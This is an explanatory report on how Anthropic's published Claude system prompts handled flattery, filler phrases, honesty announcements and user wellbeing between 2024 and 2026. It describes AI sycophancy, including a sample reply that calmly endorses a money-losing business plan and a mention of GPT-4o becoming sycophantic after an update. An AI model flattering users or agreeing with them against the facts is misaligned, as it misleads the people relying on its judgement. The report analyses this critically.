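# Wellbeing and anti-flattery clauses in Anthropic's published Claude system prompts, 2024 to 2026

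## What Anthropic publishes and how to read it

Claude is a family of large language models from Anthropic, an American AI company, and also the name of the chat service that runs on them. Anthropic starts every conversation on the Claude website and apps with instructions that the user does not see, called the system prompt. It has published the core of these instructions in its documentation since August 2024. Much of the text covers products, formatting and dates, but two groups of clauses, or individual instructions, concern how Claude treats the user. One group covers the user's wellbeing, including mental health, self-harm, disordered eating and dependence on Claude. The other forbids filler, flattery and empty praise. Anthropic has repeatedly rewritten both groups as it released new models, and readers can follow the changes clause by clause in the published texts.

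### System prompts, post-training and the constitution

A language model writes a reply by continuing the text it receives, one small piece at a time. In the Claude app, that text starts with the system prompt, which the operator of a chat service places before the conversation to instruct the model. Any earlier messages come next, followed by the user's new one. Because the model continues from all of this text, an instruction in the system prompt can shape an answer many messages later. VentureBeat, reporting on the first release, compared system prompts to operating instructions. A recent example, the prompt for Claude Opus 5, opens with a description of Anthropic's products, then gives rules about refusals, medical questions, tone, wellbeing and politics, and closes with the date at which the model's knowledge stops and a single line asking for reasonably concise answers.

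The system prompt is only one part of the model's context. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* lists it alongside memory, project instruction files and other sources.

Post-training happens before the model is given a system prompt, and it changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. Post-training then shapes how it behaves as an assistant, for instance by showing it good replies or by rewarding some of its own replies over others. A habit learned this way remains with or without a system prompt. Nobody can look it up in a document, so the only way to find it is to test the model.

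Anthropic's constitution for Claude is a public document that describes the values, character and priorities the company wants the model to have. Like a system prompt, it describes in plain English how Claude should behave, but Anthropic uses it in training, so it influences Claude through the weights. It also mostly states general aims, while a prompt clause can be as narrow as the rule in the Opus 5 prompt that Claude should ask no more than one question per reply.

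One reason to put a rule in the prompt, even though training reaches further, is speed. Anthropic can change a prompt without retraining the model and risking disturbing some other behaviour. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who has followed these texts closely, described a long new ban on reproducing song lyrics that appeared in one prompt in September 2026, within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. He doubted that this was a coincidence, though Anthropic gave no reason.

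Some information is also too recent to be in Claude's training data. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Anthropic included a notice about these events in the Opus 5 prompt, explaining that Claude has no other source for them because they happened after its training data ended.

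An instruction can also patch a fault that training left in a particular model. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, compared such instructions to warning signs, which hint that somebody once did what they forbid. Anthropic has confirmed at least one such patch. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (the report published with a model on its abilities, safety tests and behaviour), Anthropic said that updates to the chat app's prompt had largely dealt with some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm.

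However, a fix made in the system prompt applies only where that prompt is used. Developers who build their own products on Claude through the application programming interface (API) write their own system prompt or use none. This is useful when a rule suits a general chat app but might get in the way of, say, a tool for clinicians, but a rule that ought to hold everywhere is better added in post-training. Prompt text also requires extra computation, since the model has to process every clause in every conversation, even though each clause is irrelevant to the great majority of them.

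Either method can address sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user with agreement or praise at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic model might call a financially unsound business plan brilliant, or abandon a correct answer because the user objected to it. Post-training can also encourage sycophancy, because people who rate replies tend to like being agreed with and the model learns from their ratings. Opening praise, where a reply starts by complimenting the user's question, idea or observation, is a related but smaller problem, since "Great question" need not make the rest of the answer less accurate. The instructions against flattery address both, but a model could well stop opening with praise and still agree with users who are wrong.

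### The archive since August 2024

Anthropic began publishing its system prompts in late August 2024, starting with those for Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All three were dated 12 July 2024, about six weeks earlier. Willison (2024), in *Anthropic Release Notes*, recorded the release on 26 August and Anthropic's promise to update the page as the prompts changed. Alex Albert, the company's head of developer relations, also said on X that Anthropic would log changes to the default prompts on the Claude website and in its mobile apps, and VentureBeat quoted him.

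Some of the text was already known before Anthropic began publishing its prompts. Amanda Askell, a researcher at Anthropic, had gone through a Claude prompt in public in March 2024, and extracting hidden prompts from chatbots had become something of a hobby. Anthropic added an ongoing official record of the prompts, but kept the models' weights, training data and code private.

For about two years the record was a single long page, Anthropic's *System Prompts*, with dated entries under a heading for each model and bold type for changes between versions. By 2 September 2026, when Willison looked again, Anthropic had replaced it with an index and a separate page for each model. Some of the new pages still mark changes. Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026), for example, uses double asterisks around altered text. Anthropic translates the titles of these pages into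 several languages but leaves the prompts in English. The marks do not separate important changes from trivial ones. In the January 2026 entry of Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Haiku 4.5* (2026), some of the marks surround only an updated list of model names.

The marks also compare only versions of one model's prompt, so readers have to compare the prompts of different models separately. Willison has built a public repository for this, with a file for each model and each model family and a history back-dated to match the prompts' dates. A program checks for changes daily, and an OpenAI model summarises them, partly because Willison does not trust Claude to summarise instructions that may be influencing it at the time.

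The layout of the texts has changed as well. The Claude Opus 4.1 prompt, in Anthropic's *Prompt di sistema di Claude Opus 4.1* (2025), still opened as plain prose. By January 2026 Anthropic was dividing prompts into labelled parts, and in the 2026 texts that follow, most of the instructions on mental health and self-destructive behaviour are in a part tagged user_wellbeing (the wellbeing section). A prompt's length is a poor guide to how much Anthropic asks of a model. Copes found in *What I learned reading Claude's system prompts* that a Claude 3.5 Sonnet entry from November 2024 was longer than the prompts for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Opus 5, but only because it held two similar sets of instructions, one for text chats and one for chats with images.

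| Model | Date of published prompt |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12 July 2024 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 12 July 2024; 29 May 2026 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12 July 2024; November 2024 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22 October 2024 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 October 2025; 19 November 2025; 18 January 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19 November 2025 (a revision) |
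| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025; 18 January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026; 30 October 2026; 9 November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026; 30 October 2026; 9 November 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 |

Most of these dates come from Anthropic's own pages, such as *Claude Haiku 3.5 시스템 프롬프트* (2024) and *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). The date for Opus 4.6 comes from Willison (2026), who compared that prompt with its successor. The list is incomplete. By Willison's count, Anthropic revised the Opus 4 prompt twice after its release. Anthropic's *system prompts* archive also had an entry for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, but firm prompt dates are lacking for that model, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5.

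No dated prompt for the four newest models had appeared by early December 2026. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*, and Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 were also available by then.

The published record may be missing a version of the Haiku 4.5 prompt. Willison (2025) noted at the time that Anthropic had added a clause about rude users on 19 November 2025. But when he described the Haiku 4.5 page in September 2026, he mentioned only the original October text and the January revision. He may have left out the November version, or some intermediate versions may have been lost in the reorganisation.

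### What the archive leaves out

Anthropic has said from the start that the published prompts do not apply to the API. A researcher who queries a Claude model through the API without adding the published prompt is testing the model's training, not the effect of the clauses. The archive also omits the prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's tools for programming and office work, which Willison regrets.

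Anthropic's index page, *System prompts*, used to refer to "a system prompt" for the website and mobile apps, as though each model had only one. By late November 2026, the page stated that, for current models, Anthropic publishes a single version of the core prompt and uses that version only in some of the chats where web search is off. All other chats, including every chat with web search on, use unpublished versions.

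Because of the word "some", even a user who has switched web search off cannot be sure of getting the published text. How far the unpublished versions differ is unknown. They may share the whole wellbeing section and differ only in how they handle search results, which would be the obvious reason for a separate version, but Anthropic does not say so. The presence of a clause in the archive therefore does not show that a given user's chat contained it.

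The app adds other instructions to the core prompt. Willison came across them by asking Fable 5.1 about a tool that lets Claude end abusive conversations. The published Fable 5.1 prompt does not mention the tool, but the model described detailed rules for it. When asked where the rules came from, it listed several added blocks: the rules for ending conversations, notes on the memory system, tools for searching past chats, guidelines for web search and citation, and instructions for creating files. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence by itself, since models can invent such things. This one is more believable than most because the previous model's published prompt did mention the tool, and because Willison had already written in May 2025 about leaked tool instructions that Anthropic had left out of its release. Some tool instructions do appear in the published prompts,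 though. The one for Opus 4.7 includes a section on how to look for available tools.

The Opus 5 prompt lists six reminders or warnings that Anthropic may also send to Claude during a chat, when a classifier reacts to a message or some other condition is met. One is the long-conversation reminder, which Anthropic may append to a user's message in a long chat to restate instructions to Claude. The prompt names these messages but doesn't include their wording.

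Anthropic redirects some questions put to the Fable models to Opus 5 as a safeguard. By Anthropic's own figure, this happens in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. The Opus 5 prompt includes an explanation for users who are confused by the switch. A person who selected Fable 5.1 may therefore have received an answer shaped by the Opus 5 prompt.

### Reading absences and dates

A rule may still be in force after its clause disappears from the published prompt. For example, the Fable 5 prompt of June 2026 allowed Claude to use a tool to end a conversation if a user became abusive, after a single warning. The Fable 5.1 prompt published in September omitted that passage, but Fable 5.1 described the option as still in force, with fuller conditions, in a block that Anthropic does not publish.

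A rule can also become unnecessary because a newer model behaves as required without it. Anthropic reports that it removed over 80 per cent of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. This shows that a large cut in a prompt can leave the behaviour Anthropic measures unchanged, but Claude Code is a programming tool, and the result should not be assumed to hold for conversations about suicide or flattery. Anthropic may also sometimes have simply changed its mind. The archive records the new wording but seldom the reason, so readers can rarely tell which of these happened.

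Dates can also mislead because Anthropic keeps a separate prompt for each model and goes on revising the older ones. The prompts in date order are therefore not successive drafts of one document. The page for Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 3 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), has an entry dated 29 May 2026, though the model's knowledge ends in August 2023. That is one day after the date Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) gives for the Opus 4.8 prompt. Nobody would take the Claude 3 text for a revision of the Opus 4.8 one, but the mistake is much easier to make with models that are closer together.

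One clause warns Claude against reflective listening, the practice of repeating a person's feelings back to them, where this would amplify the distress. It appears in the April 2026 prompt for Opus 4.7 (Anthropic, *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7*, 2026) and the June prompt for Fable 5 (Anthropic, *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5*, 2026). The first prompt for Opus 5, from July, lacks the clause, but Anthropic had added it by October (Anthropic, *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5*, 2026). The Opus 4.7 prompt still contains it in November. Reading the archive as one document could therefore give the false impression that Anthropic dropped the rule in summer and restored it in autumn.

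Comparisons are therefore safest between two entries for the same model. When Anthropic changed the Opus 5 prompt between July and October, the model name stayed the same, and Anthropic is unlikely to have reworded the prompt to compensate for a change in training. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 differ in both the prompt and the model. Fable 5 and Opus 5 also belong to different product lines, which Anthropic offered side by side.

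A new date doesn't guarantee a new rule, either. Anthropic revised the prompts for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 on 9 November 2026, the day it launched Fable 5.2, and both revisions updated the list of available models. The Opus 5 revision also expanded the guidance on helping people decide how to vote, but its wellbeing section is identical to the one from 30 October.

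## Bans on filler words and opening praise

The oldest published rule of this kind is in the Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompt dated 12 July 2024. Anthropic told the model to answer directly, without "unnecessary affirmations or filler phrases" such as "Certainly!", "Of course!", "Absolutely!", "Great!" and "Sure!". It also told Claude not to open with "Certainly" in any way. Anthropic later dropped this rule and added others. In October 2024 it banned Claude from announcing its honesty, in May 2025 from opening with praise, and in February 2026 from using the words "genuinely" and "honestly".

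### From "Certainly!" to "I aim to be direct"

Anthropic did not explain the July rule. "Certainly!" is harmless in a single reply, but it adds no information, and frequent users would see it many times a day. It also implies that Claude can help before Claude has established whether it can. The general rule already covered "Certainly", so the extra sentence suggests that this word was the most persistent of the five.

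Another rule in the same prompt required Claude, when it could not or would not do a task, to say so without apologising and to avoid starting with "I'm sorry" or "I apologize". The Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku prompts of the same date had neither rule. Perhaps only Claude 3.5 Sonnet had these habits, but the other two prompts were very short (Haiku's had seven sentences) and left out nearly everything else as well.

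The September 2024 revision kept the wording. On 22 October Anthropic replaced it with a similarly structured instruction to respond without "unnecessary caveats" such as "I aim to be direct", "I need to be honest" and "I should be direct", and never to comment on Claude's own "purported directness or honesty". Anthropic also removed the bans on "Certainly" and on apologetic refusals, and cut the word "directly" from the July statement that Claude "responds directly to all human messages". Anthropic may have found that a model told to be direct tends to announce it, but this last change could equally be incidental.

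These entries are listed under one model name, but Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name in October 2024, according to the November prompt. The weights and the prompt therefore changed together, so readers can't tell from the prompts alone whether the new version had stopped saying "Certainly!". Anthropic also added a looser instruction to avoid "rote words or phrases" and vary the language, which would apply to opening every reply the same way.

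The November 2024 revision left the ban on announcing honesty unchanged, but the prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic dated 24 February 2025, had no rule about filler openings, praise or announcements of honesty. Its closest instruction was to give the shortest answer Claude could, which leaves less room for pleasantries.

### The Claude 4 ban on opening praise

Anthropic introduced its rule against opening praise on 22 May 2025, in the first prompts for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Under the rule, Claude never begins by calling a question, idea or observation "good, great, fascinating, profound, excellent, or any other positive adjective", and instead "skips the flattery and responds directly". The rule is the last instruction in the May prompts. Anthropic kept the wording in the summer revisions and gave the same rule to Opus 4.1 in August, but added other instructions after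 it, including a long one on evaluating users' theories critically.

Read literally, the ban covers only praise for a question, idea or observation at the start of a reply. "You're absolutely right" is arguably allowed, because it compliments the user and not the idea. "What a beautiful poem" is probably allowed too, since a poem is none of the three. Claude can also call a question brilliant at the end of its reply. The ban doesn't restrict agreement, so Claude can endorse a bad idea throughout a reply if it doesn't open with a compliment. The phrase "skips the flattery" suggests a wider purpose, and a capable model would probably extend the rule to obvious variants, but the text doesn't require it.

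The ban also makes no exception for praise that the user has earned. If a student finds a real gap in a textbook proof, Claude may not open by calling the observation excellent. This restriction seems minor, because Claude can praise the observation a sentence later or show its value by taking the gap seriously.

A rule against opening praise is easy to follow and easy to test, although it doesn't cover flattery later in the reply. Claude can obey it without judging whether the user's idea is good. A tester can collect a thousand replies and count the compliments in their first sentences, and a simple program could do most of that work. Testing for undeserved agreement takes far more effort, because the tester has to know how good each idea was and how much criticism a fair answer would have contained.

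The rule might also make criticism a little more likely by removing the opening compliment. A model continues from its own words as well as the user's, so a reply that begins by calling a plan brilliant is more likely to go on in the same spirit. This is conjecture, and the prompts contain no evidence for it.

### An example: a weak business plan

Suppose a user wants to leave a salaried job and put £30,000 of savings into a monthly house-plant subscription business. The user expects to gain 2,000 subscribers within a year by word of mouth. Each box will sell for £20. The plant and pot cost £11, packaging £3, postage £5 and card fees about £1. These costs add up to £20, so the business would earn nothing on each box, even before the user pays for a website, advertising or replacements for plants that arrive dead.

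If a reply begins "What a fantastic idea!" and then suggests company names and a launch offer, the Claude 4 rule forbids only the first sentence.

Without that sentence, the reply might open by saying that subscriptions bring in predictable income and that house plants suit them well. It could then suggest the same company names and launch offer. This version follows the rule's wording but still leaves the user believing that the plan is sound, and its sober tone might even make the endorsement more convincing.

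In a critical reply, Claude would first point out that £20 a box leaves no profit, so 2,000 subscribers would earn the user no more than twenty would. It would then ask why anyone should expect word of mouth to bring in so many customers, and suggest selling fifty boxes at a higher price before resigning. The calculation is the useful part of this reply, and a ban on opening praise does nothing to encourage it.

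Claude could also write "Great idea, but you would make no money on it". This reply breaks the rule but helps the user much more than the sober endorsement does. A tester who counted only opening compliments would wrongly rank the endorsement higher.

### How the ban left the published prompts

Anthropic stopped including the ban in prompts for new models after a little over four months. Claude Sonnet 4.5's first prompt, dated 29 September 2025, doesn't have it, and neither does Haiku 4.5's prompt of 15 October.

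Anthropic has added text to some old entries without changing their dates, so those dates need checking. By April 2026, the entries for the first Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 prompts included a section on political even-handedness that is missing from an October 2025 copy of the archive. But both the October and April versions omit the ban from these two prompts and include it in the Opus 4.1 prompt. The ban presumably still applied for people using Opus 4.1 in April 2026, since the archive had no later prompt for that model.

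Anthropic removed many other instructions at the same time. It thoroughly rewrote the prompt for Sonnet 4.5, sorted it into tagged parts, and also dropped the Claude 4 instructions on evaluating ideas critically and on discussing Claude's own consciousness. Anthropic gave no reason for these cuts. It may have found that the new model no longer opened with praise, or wanted a shorter prompt.

Anthropic could also have moved the ban elsewhere, most obviously to the long-conversation reminder. The first published prompt without the ban was also the first to mention the reminder, with the explanation that Claude "may forget its instructions over long conversations". The archive omits the reminder's wording, so only a copy extracted by a user could show whether it included the ban, and that would be weaker evidence than an official text. Even if the ban did move there, a reminder for long chats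 would not have prevented compliments in the first few replies.

For about seven weeks, the Sonnet 4.5 prompt had no general instruction against flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. It did include an instruction to share concerns openly, without "sugar coating them", but only when a user showed signs of conditions such as mania or psychosis.

### A warm tone and willingness to push back

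On 19 November 2025 Anthropic added a clause to the prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 which says that Claude treats users with kindness and avoids "negative or condescending assumptions" about their abilities, judgement or follow-through. It also says that Claude is "still willing to push back on users and be honest", provided that it does so constructively. Five days later, in the first prompt for Opus 4.5, Anthropic put a short sentence before this clause saying that Claude uses a warm tone. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet onwards, Anthropic had asked for warmth only in casual, emotional or advice-driven conversations, but the Opus 4.5 sentence has no such limit.

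This clause has lasted much longer than the ban on opening praise. Anthropic kept it for Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The July 2026 prompt for Opus 5 (Anthropic, *Invites système de Claude Opus 5*, 2026) and the September prompt for Fable 5.1 have a slightly shorter version, which no longer mentions condescension or follow-through but is the same in substance.

The clause covers a case that the ban on opening praise missed, since a reply that calmly endorses the house-plant business is hard to reconcile with a willingness to push back. However, the clause requires only that Claude be "willing" to push back, without specifying when or how hard, so two testers could easily disagree about whether a given reply complies.

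Its requirements could also conflict, because a model that has to be warm and avoid negative assumptions about the user's judgement might treat criticism of a plan as one. The word "still" suggests that Anthropic saw this conflict. Its answer is to let Claude criticise, but kindly. Users who want a blunt verdict can ask for one or change the tone in the app's preferences.

### "Genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward"

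The prompt for Opus 4.6, dated 5 February 2026, contained a new one-line rule that Claude avoids saying "genuinely", "honestly" or "straightforward". Anthropic gave no reason. The rule was also in the Sonnet 4.6 prompt twelve days later, but not in the Opus 4.7 prompt in April. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares the Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 prompts and shows that the rule was also missing from the Fable 5 prompt in June.

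The rule returned in July in the first Opus 5 prompt, this time with an explanation. Anthropic wrote that Claude is honest by default and can just state its point, and that trying to convince people with such words can "come off as disingenuous". The Fable 5.1 prompt repeats this wording exactly.

The explanation makes sense because if Claude marks one statement as honest, a reader may wonder about the others, and the word adds no evidence for what follows. "Genuinely" also tends to strengthen compliments, as in "a genuinely good idea", which makes the rule similar to the ban on opening praise. Anthropic had already forbidden "I need to be honest" in October 2024, apparently for much the same reason, since it referred to "purported" honesty.

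Avoiding a word doesn't make a model honest. Claude could leave out "honestly" and still tell the user that the house-plant business will do well. Anthropic uses one of the banned words in the Fable 5.1 prompt itself, which instructs Claude to acknowledge a person's bad experience with crisis services "proportionately and genuinely". The rule covers only what Claude writes, so the prompt doesn't break it, but the word is a slightly unfortunate choice because models pick up phrasing from their context.

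In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic also sets a more general rule that every word of a reply should add something, and notes that clichés usually don't. This rule would cover "Certainly!", "Great question" and "honestly" without naming them. It is harder to check than a list of banned words, because somebody has to decide whether a given phrase adds anything.

### Apology under abuse

A model can also please a user by apologising too much. Anthropic dropped its July 2024 rule against apologetic refusals, and for about a year afterwards it told Claude only to respond normally to rude users and mention the feedback button. In the November 2025 prompts, Anthropic went further, telling Claude that it didn't need to apologise to unnecessarily rude users and could insist on kindness and dignity.

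On 18 January 2026 Anthropic rewrote this rule for Opus 4.5. The new version starts with Claude's own errors, which Claude should admit and fix without "collapsing into self-abasement, excessive apology" or surrender. Claude also should not become "increasingly submissive" if the user turns abusive. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 received new prompts on the same day but kept the November wording. Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 have the longer rule, and the Opus 5 prompt shortens it without changing much.

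Suppose a user shouts at Claude because a spreadsheet formula doesn't work. If the formula is wrong, the January rule clearly requires Claude to say what went wrong and correct it without apologizing repeatedly. The guidance is less clear if the formula is right and the user has pasted it into the wrong cell. The Claude 4 prompts had a separate instruction for that situation, to think a correction through before accepting it, because users make mistakes too. Anthropic dropped that instruction with Sonnet 4.5. The warning against surrender covers some of the same ground, but it is part of a rule about mistakes Claude has actually made.

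### Are these rules patches?

Drew Breunig, who blogs about AI, has argued that many such instructions are hotfixes, which this report calls patches. He says Anthropic notices unwanted behaviour, adds an instruction against it, trains the next model to avoid it, and then deletes the instruction.

Breunig's first evidence came from a Claude 3.7 Sonnet prompt that Ásgeir Thor Johnson, who collects such texts, had extracted in May 2025. It ran to 16,739 words, nearly 80 per cent of them about tools. The rest included instructions to count letters one at a time, to quote the conditions of a classic puzzle before solving it, and to avoid hackneyed imagery in poems. All three were missing from the Claude 4 prompt, as the published versions confirm. Breunig then asked the new model how many R's there are in "strawberry", and it answered correctly. He concluded that post-training had almost certainly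 replaced the instructions. One line on his list remained, a notice that Donald Trump is president, but it supplies a recent fact rather than correcting a habit.

Breunig thought the ban on opening praise was a new patch, clearly made in response to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had become notably sycophantic after an update in April 2025. He thought Anthropic had run out of time to train against the same fault. The timing fits, since the ban appeared within about a month, but he gives no other evidence, and Anthropic had already listed "Great!" as filler in July 2024. The ban also names adjectives as specific as "fascinating" and "profound", which look as though somebody took them from Claude's own replies. Both explanations could be true if the problem with GPT-4o made Claude's existing habit seem more urgent.

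The order in which the bans came and went offers a broader test of the account.

| Published prompts | Ban on filler, praise or claims of honesty |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, July and September 2024 | "Certainly!" and similar openings |
| New version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October and November 2024 | Announcements of directness or honesty |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | None |
| Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, May to August 2025 | Opening praise |
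| Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, September 2025 to January 2026 | None |
| Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, February 2026 | "Genuinely", "honestly", "straightforward" |
| Opus 4.7, April 2026, and Fable 5, June 2026 | No ban on those three words |
| Opus 5, July 2026, and Fable 5.1, September 2026 | The same three words, with a reason |

Much of this fits the table, where every ban disappears when a new model arrives, as expected if training has made the rule unnecessary. But Anthropic also tends to rewrite the whole prompt for a new model, so the timing doesn't show whether training fixed the habit or Anthropic just dropped the rule. Breunig's strawberry question is better evidence because it tests behaviour. However, it is only one question, and a famous one, and he reports no similar test for opening praise.

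Anthropic published two prompts for Claude 3.5 Haiku under the date 22 October 2024, one for text chats and one for chats with images. Only the text version bans announcements of honesty. The image version mentions Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, so Anthropic must have written it later than its date suggests. Much of it also matches the prompt for that newer model. Since both Haiku prompts are for the same model, copying explains the missing ban better than training does.

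The rule about "honestly" is harder to reconcile with the idea that training makes a patch permanently unnecessary. Anthropic banned professions of honesty in 2024, dropped the ban, introduced a similar one in February 2026, dropped that and brought it back in July. These could all still be patches, because each model goes through a new round of training and a habit absent from one may reappear in the next. In that case, a missing clause shows at most that one model didn't need it.

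Breunig also called the Fable 5.1 version of this rule a hotfix, and guessed that the habit was hard to train out or that somebody had reported it too late. He compared only Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 and did not mention the rule's earlier appearances. Those make a late report less likely, because Anthropic had been writing rules against these words for almost seven months. Anthropic may also have copied the sentence from the Opus 5 prompt without checking whether Fable 5.1 needed it. Breunig suggested watching whether the rule appears in the prompts for the next generation of models.

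Other instructions don't look like patches. The push-back clause, for example, has appeared in prompts for at least eight models and reads as a standing description of how Anthropic wants Claude to treat people. Anthropic has also reused old text. In October 2024 it told Claude to converse authentically and without "relying on generic statements". That passage stayed in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet prompt, was missing from the prompts for Claude 4 through Opus 4.7, and returned almost word for word in the Opus 5 prompt in July 2026.

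## The clause against facilitating self-destructive behaviour

In its main wellbeing clause, Anthropic tells Claude to avoid "encouraging or facilitating self-destructive behaviors", even when a user asks for this. Anthropic first used the clause on 24 February 2025, in the prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and has now included it nearly unchanged in the prompts for at least a dozen models. The clause has lasted far longer than any of Anthropic's bans on filler or praise. The two main edits came in November 2025, when Anthropic removed a far broader sentence that had accompanied the clause, and in February 2026, when it added self-harm to the examples.

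### Sympathy and risk warnings in late 2024

The July 2024 prompts contained nothing about the user's wellbeing. On 22 October 2024 Anthropic told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to be "always sensitive to human suffering" and to express "sympathy, concern, and well wishes" for anyone who is ill, is suffering or has died. The sentence seems hastily written, since it includes the dead among the people Claude should wish well.

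This instruction covered what Claude expressed, not what it helped with. If a user with liver disease asked for a drinking game, Claude could express sympathy for the illness and then supply the game. The rest of the October prompt dealt with danger mainly by having Claude give people information. Claude could give facts about risky activities if it didn't promote them and explained the risks thoroughly. If a request seemed harmful, Claude was supposed to help with the most plausible harmless version and ask whether that was what the user wanted. Neither rule singled out harm that users might do to themselves.

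Anthropic kept these instructions in November 2024 but dropped the sympathy line and the line on risky activities from the Claude 3.7 Sonnet prompt, which introduced the new clause. Under the 2024 wording, Claude could give the facts to a user who understood the risks, but the 2025 clause requires it to withhold some kinds of help however well the user understands the risks.

In May 2025, Anthropic brought sympathy back in a different form, telling the Claude 4 models to provide "emotional support" alongside accurate medical or psychological information. From Opus 4.5 onwards, it dropped the emotional support wording and kept the request for accurate information, although the same prompt also asked for a warm tone. The prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 still had the emotional support wording in January 2026.

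The Claude 3.5 Haiku prompt for chats with images also contains the full clause, but its October 2024 date is wrong, so it can't be used to show that this text is earlier.

### Reading the clause phrase by phrase

The clause begins with the statement that Claude "cares about people's wellbeing". This motive for the rule could guide Claude in situations the clause doesn't list.

"Encouraging" and "facilitating" cover different things. Telling a problem gambler that a big win must be due would encourage the gambling. Explaining how to get round a block that the gambler had asked betting sites to impose would facilitate it, even if Claude added that it disapproved. The word "facilitating" therefore extends the clause to help given without encouragement, but it is hard to say how much help counts. Explaining roulette odds also helps a gambler a little, and Anthropic presumably doesn't want Claude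 to withhold that.

Harm reduction is an especially difficult case. If someone who plans to take an illegal drug tonight asks how much is safe, an answer could make the drug easier to use but could also prevent a death. The clause doesn't specify which consideration takes priority. In June 2026, Anthropic settled the question for Fable 5 with a separate instruction that Claude should generally decline to give doses, timings and combinations for illicit drugs, even for harm reduction, but should provide information that could save a life. The Opus 5 prompts of October and November lack this instruction, so Opus 5 has only the general clause and its training to guide it.

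The original clause listed three self-destructive behaviours after the words "such as", so they are examples and Claude can add to them. The first is addiction. The second is "disordered or unhealthy approaches to eating or exercise". "Unhealthy" covers much more than clinical disorders, and a strict reader could apply it to a crash diet before a wedding or a marathon on an injured knee. Anthropic later wrote a separate, much stricter rule on giving diet numbers to people who show signs of disordered eating.

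The third item is "highly negative self-talk or self-criticism". The word "highly" leaves ordinary self-criticism outside the clause. This is also the only item that consists of words, so Claude can write the self-criticism itself on a user's behalf.

Under the second half of the clause, Claude also avoids "creating content that would support or reinforce" self-destructive behaviour, which would include a poster, phone reminders or a short story as well as advice given in the chat. The test is the content's likely effect, so a user's good intentions aren't enough to make it acceptable. The clause also doesn't specify whose behaviour it means, so it would cover slogans praising starvation that a user requested for an online forum, even if that user ate normally.

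The clause is harder to apply to fiction. A novelist may need an alcoholic narrator who defends drinking persuasively, and such a monologue can depict the behaviour without reinforcing it. The clause has no exemption for fiction, so Claude has to judge how the text is likely to affect its readers.

Without the last words, "even if they request this", a user could argue that Claude was only following the wishes of the one person who might get hurt. The verb "avoids" is still softer than the "never" in the ban on opening praise, so Claude may have some room for exceptions, though a request alone isn't enough to justify one.

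### Ambiguous cases

A companion sentence covers cases where Claude can't tell whether a behaviour is self-destructive. Claude then tries to ensure that the person is happy and "is approaching things in a healthy way".

A user who asks for a plan to run every day for a month might be a keen beginner, or might feel compelled to burn off every meal. The companion sentence gives Claude reason to pay attention, but not to refuse. A sensible reply would provide the plan, make several of the days very easy, and ask how the user's running has been going. This would also fit Anthropic's instructions to Claude, from Sonnet 4.5 onwards, to do its best with an ambiguous query before asking for clarification and to avoid asking more than one question per reply.

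Under the Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 prompts, Claude assumes that an ambiguous request is legal and legitimate if it could be, but checks when the doubt is about health. This difference makes some sense, because people with an addiction or an eating disorder may have a legal right to what they are asking for and may sincerely believe that nothing is wrong.

The word "happy" is odd, though, because Claude cannot ensure that anyone is happy, and the runner who feels compelled to exercise might be happiest with the most punishing plan. A model that focused on keeping users happy would also be close to sycophantic. The second half of the sentence presumably guards against this, and Anthropic has never changed that half.

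### The "best interests" sentence

Until November 2025, the same paragraph ended with a third, much broader sentence, under which Claude "does not generate content that is not in the person's best interests", even on request. An October 2025 copy of the archive includes this sentence in the prompts for both Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic removed it from both in the revisions of 19 November. The entries for those revisions do not mark changed text, so readers can find the deletion only by comparing the versions.

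The sentence was connected to self-destructive behaviour only by its position in the paragraph, and it applied to anything Claude might write. Read strictly, it would forbid even a limerick about a cat, because the limerick doesn't particularly serve anyone's best interests. Anthropic can't have meant that. The natural reading is that Claude shouldn't write things that go against the person's interests, which still covers a great deal.

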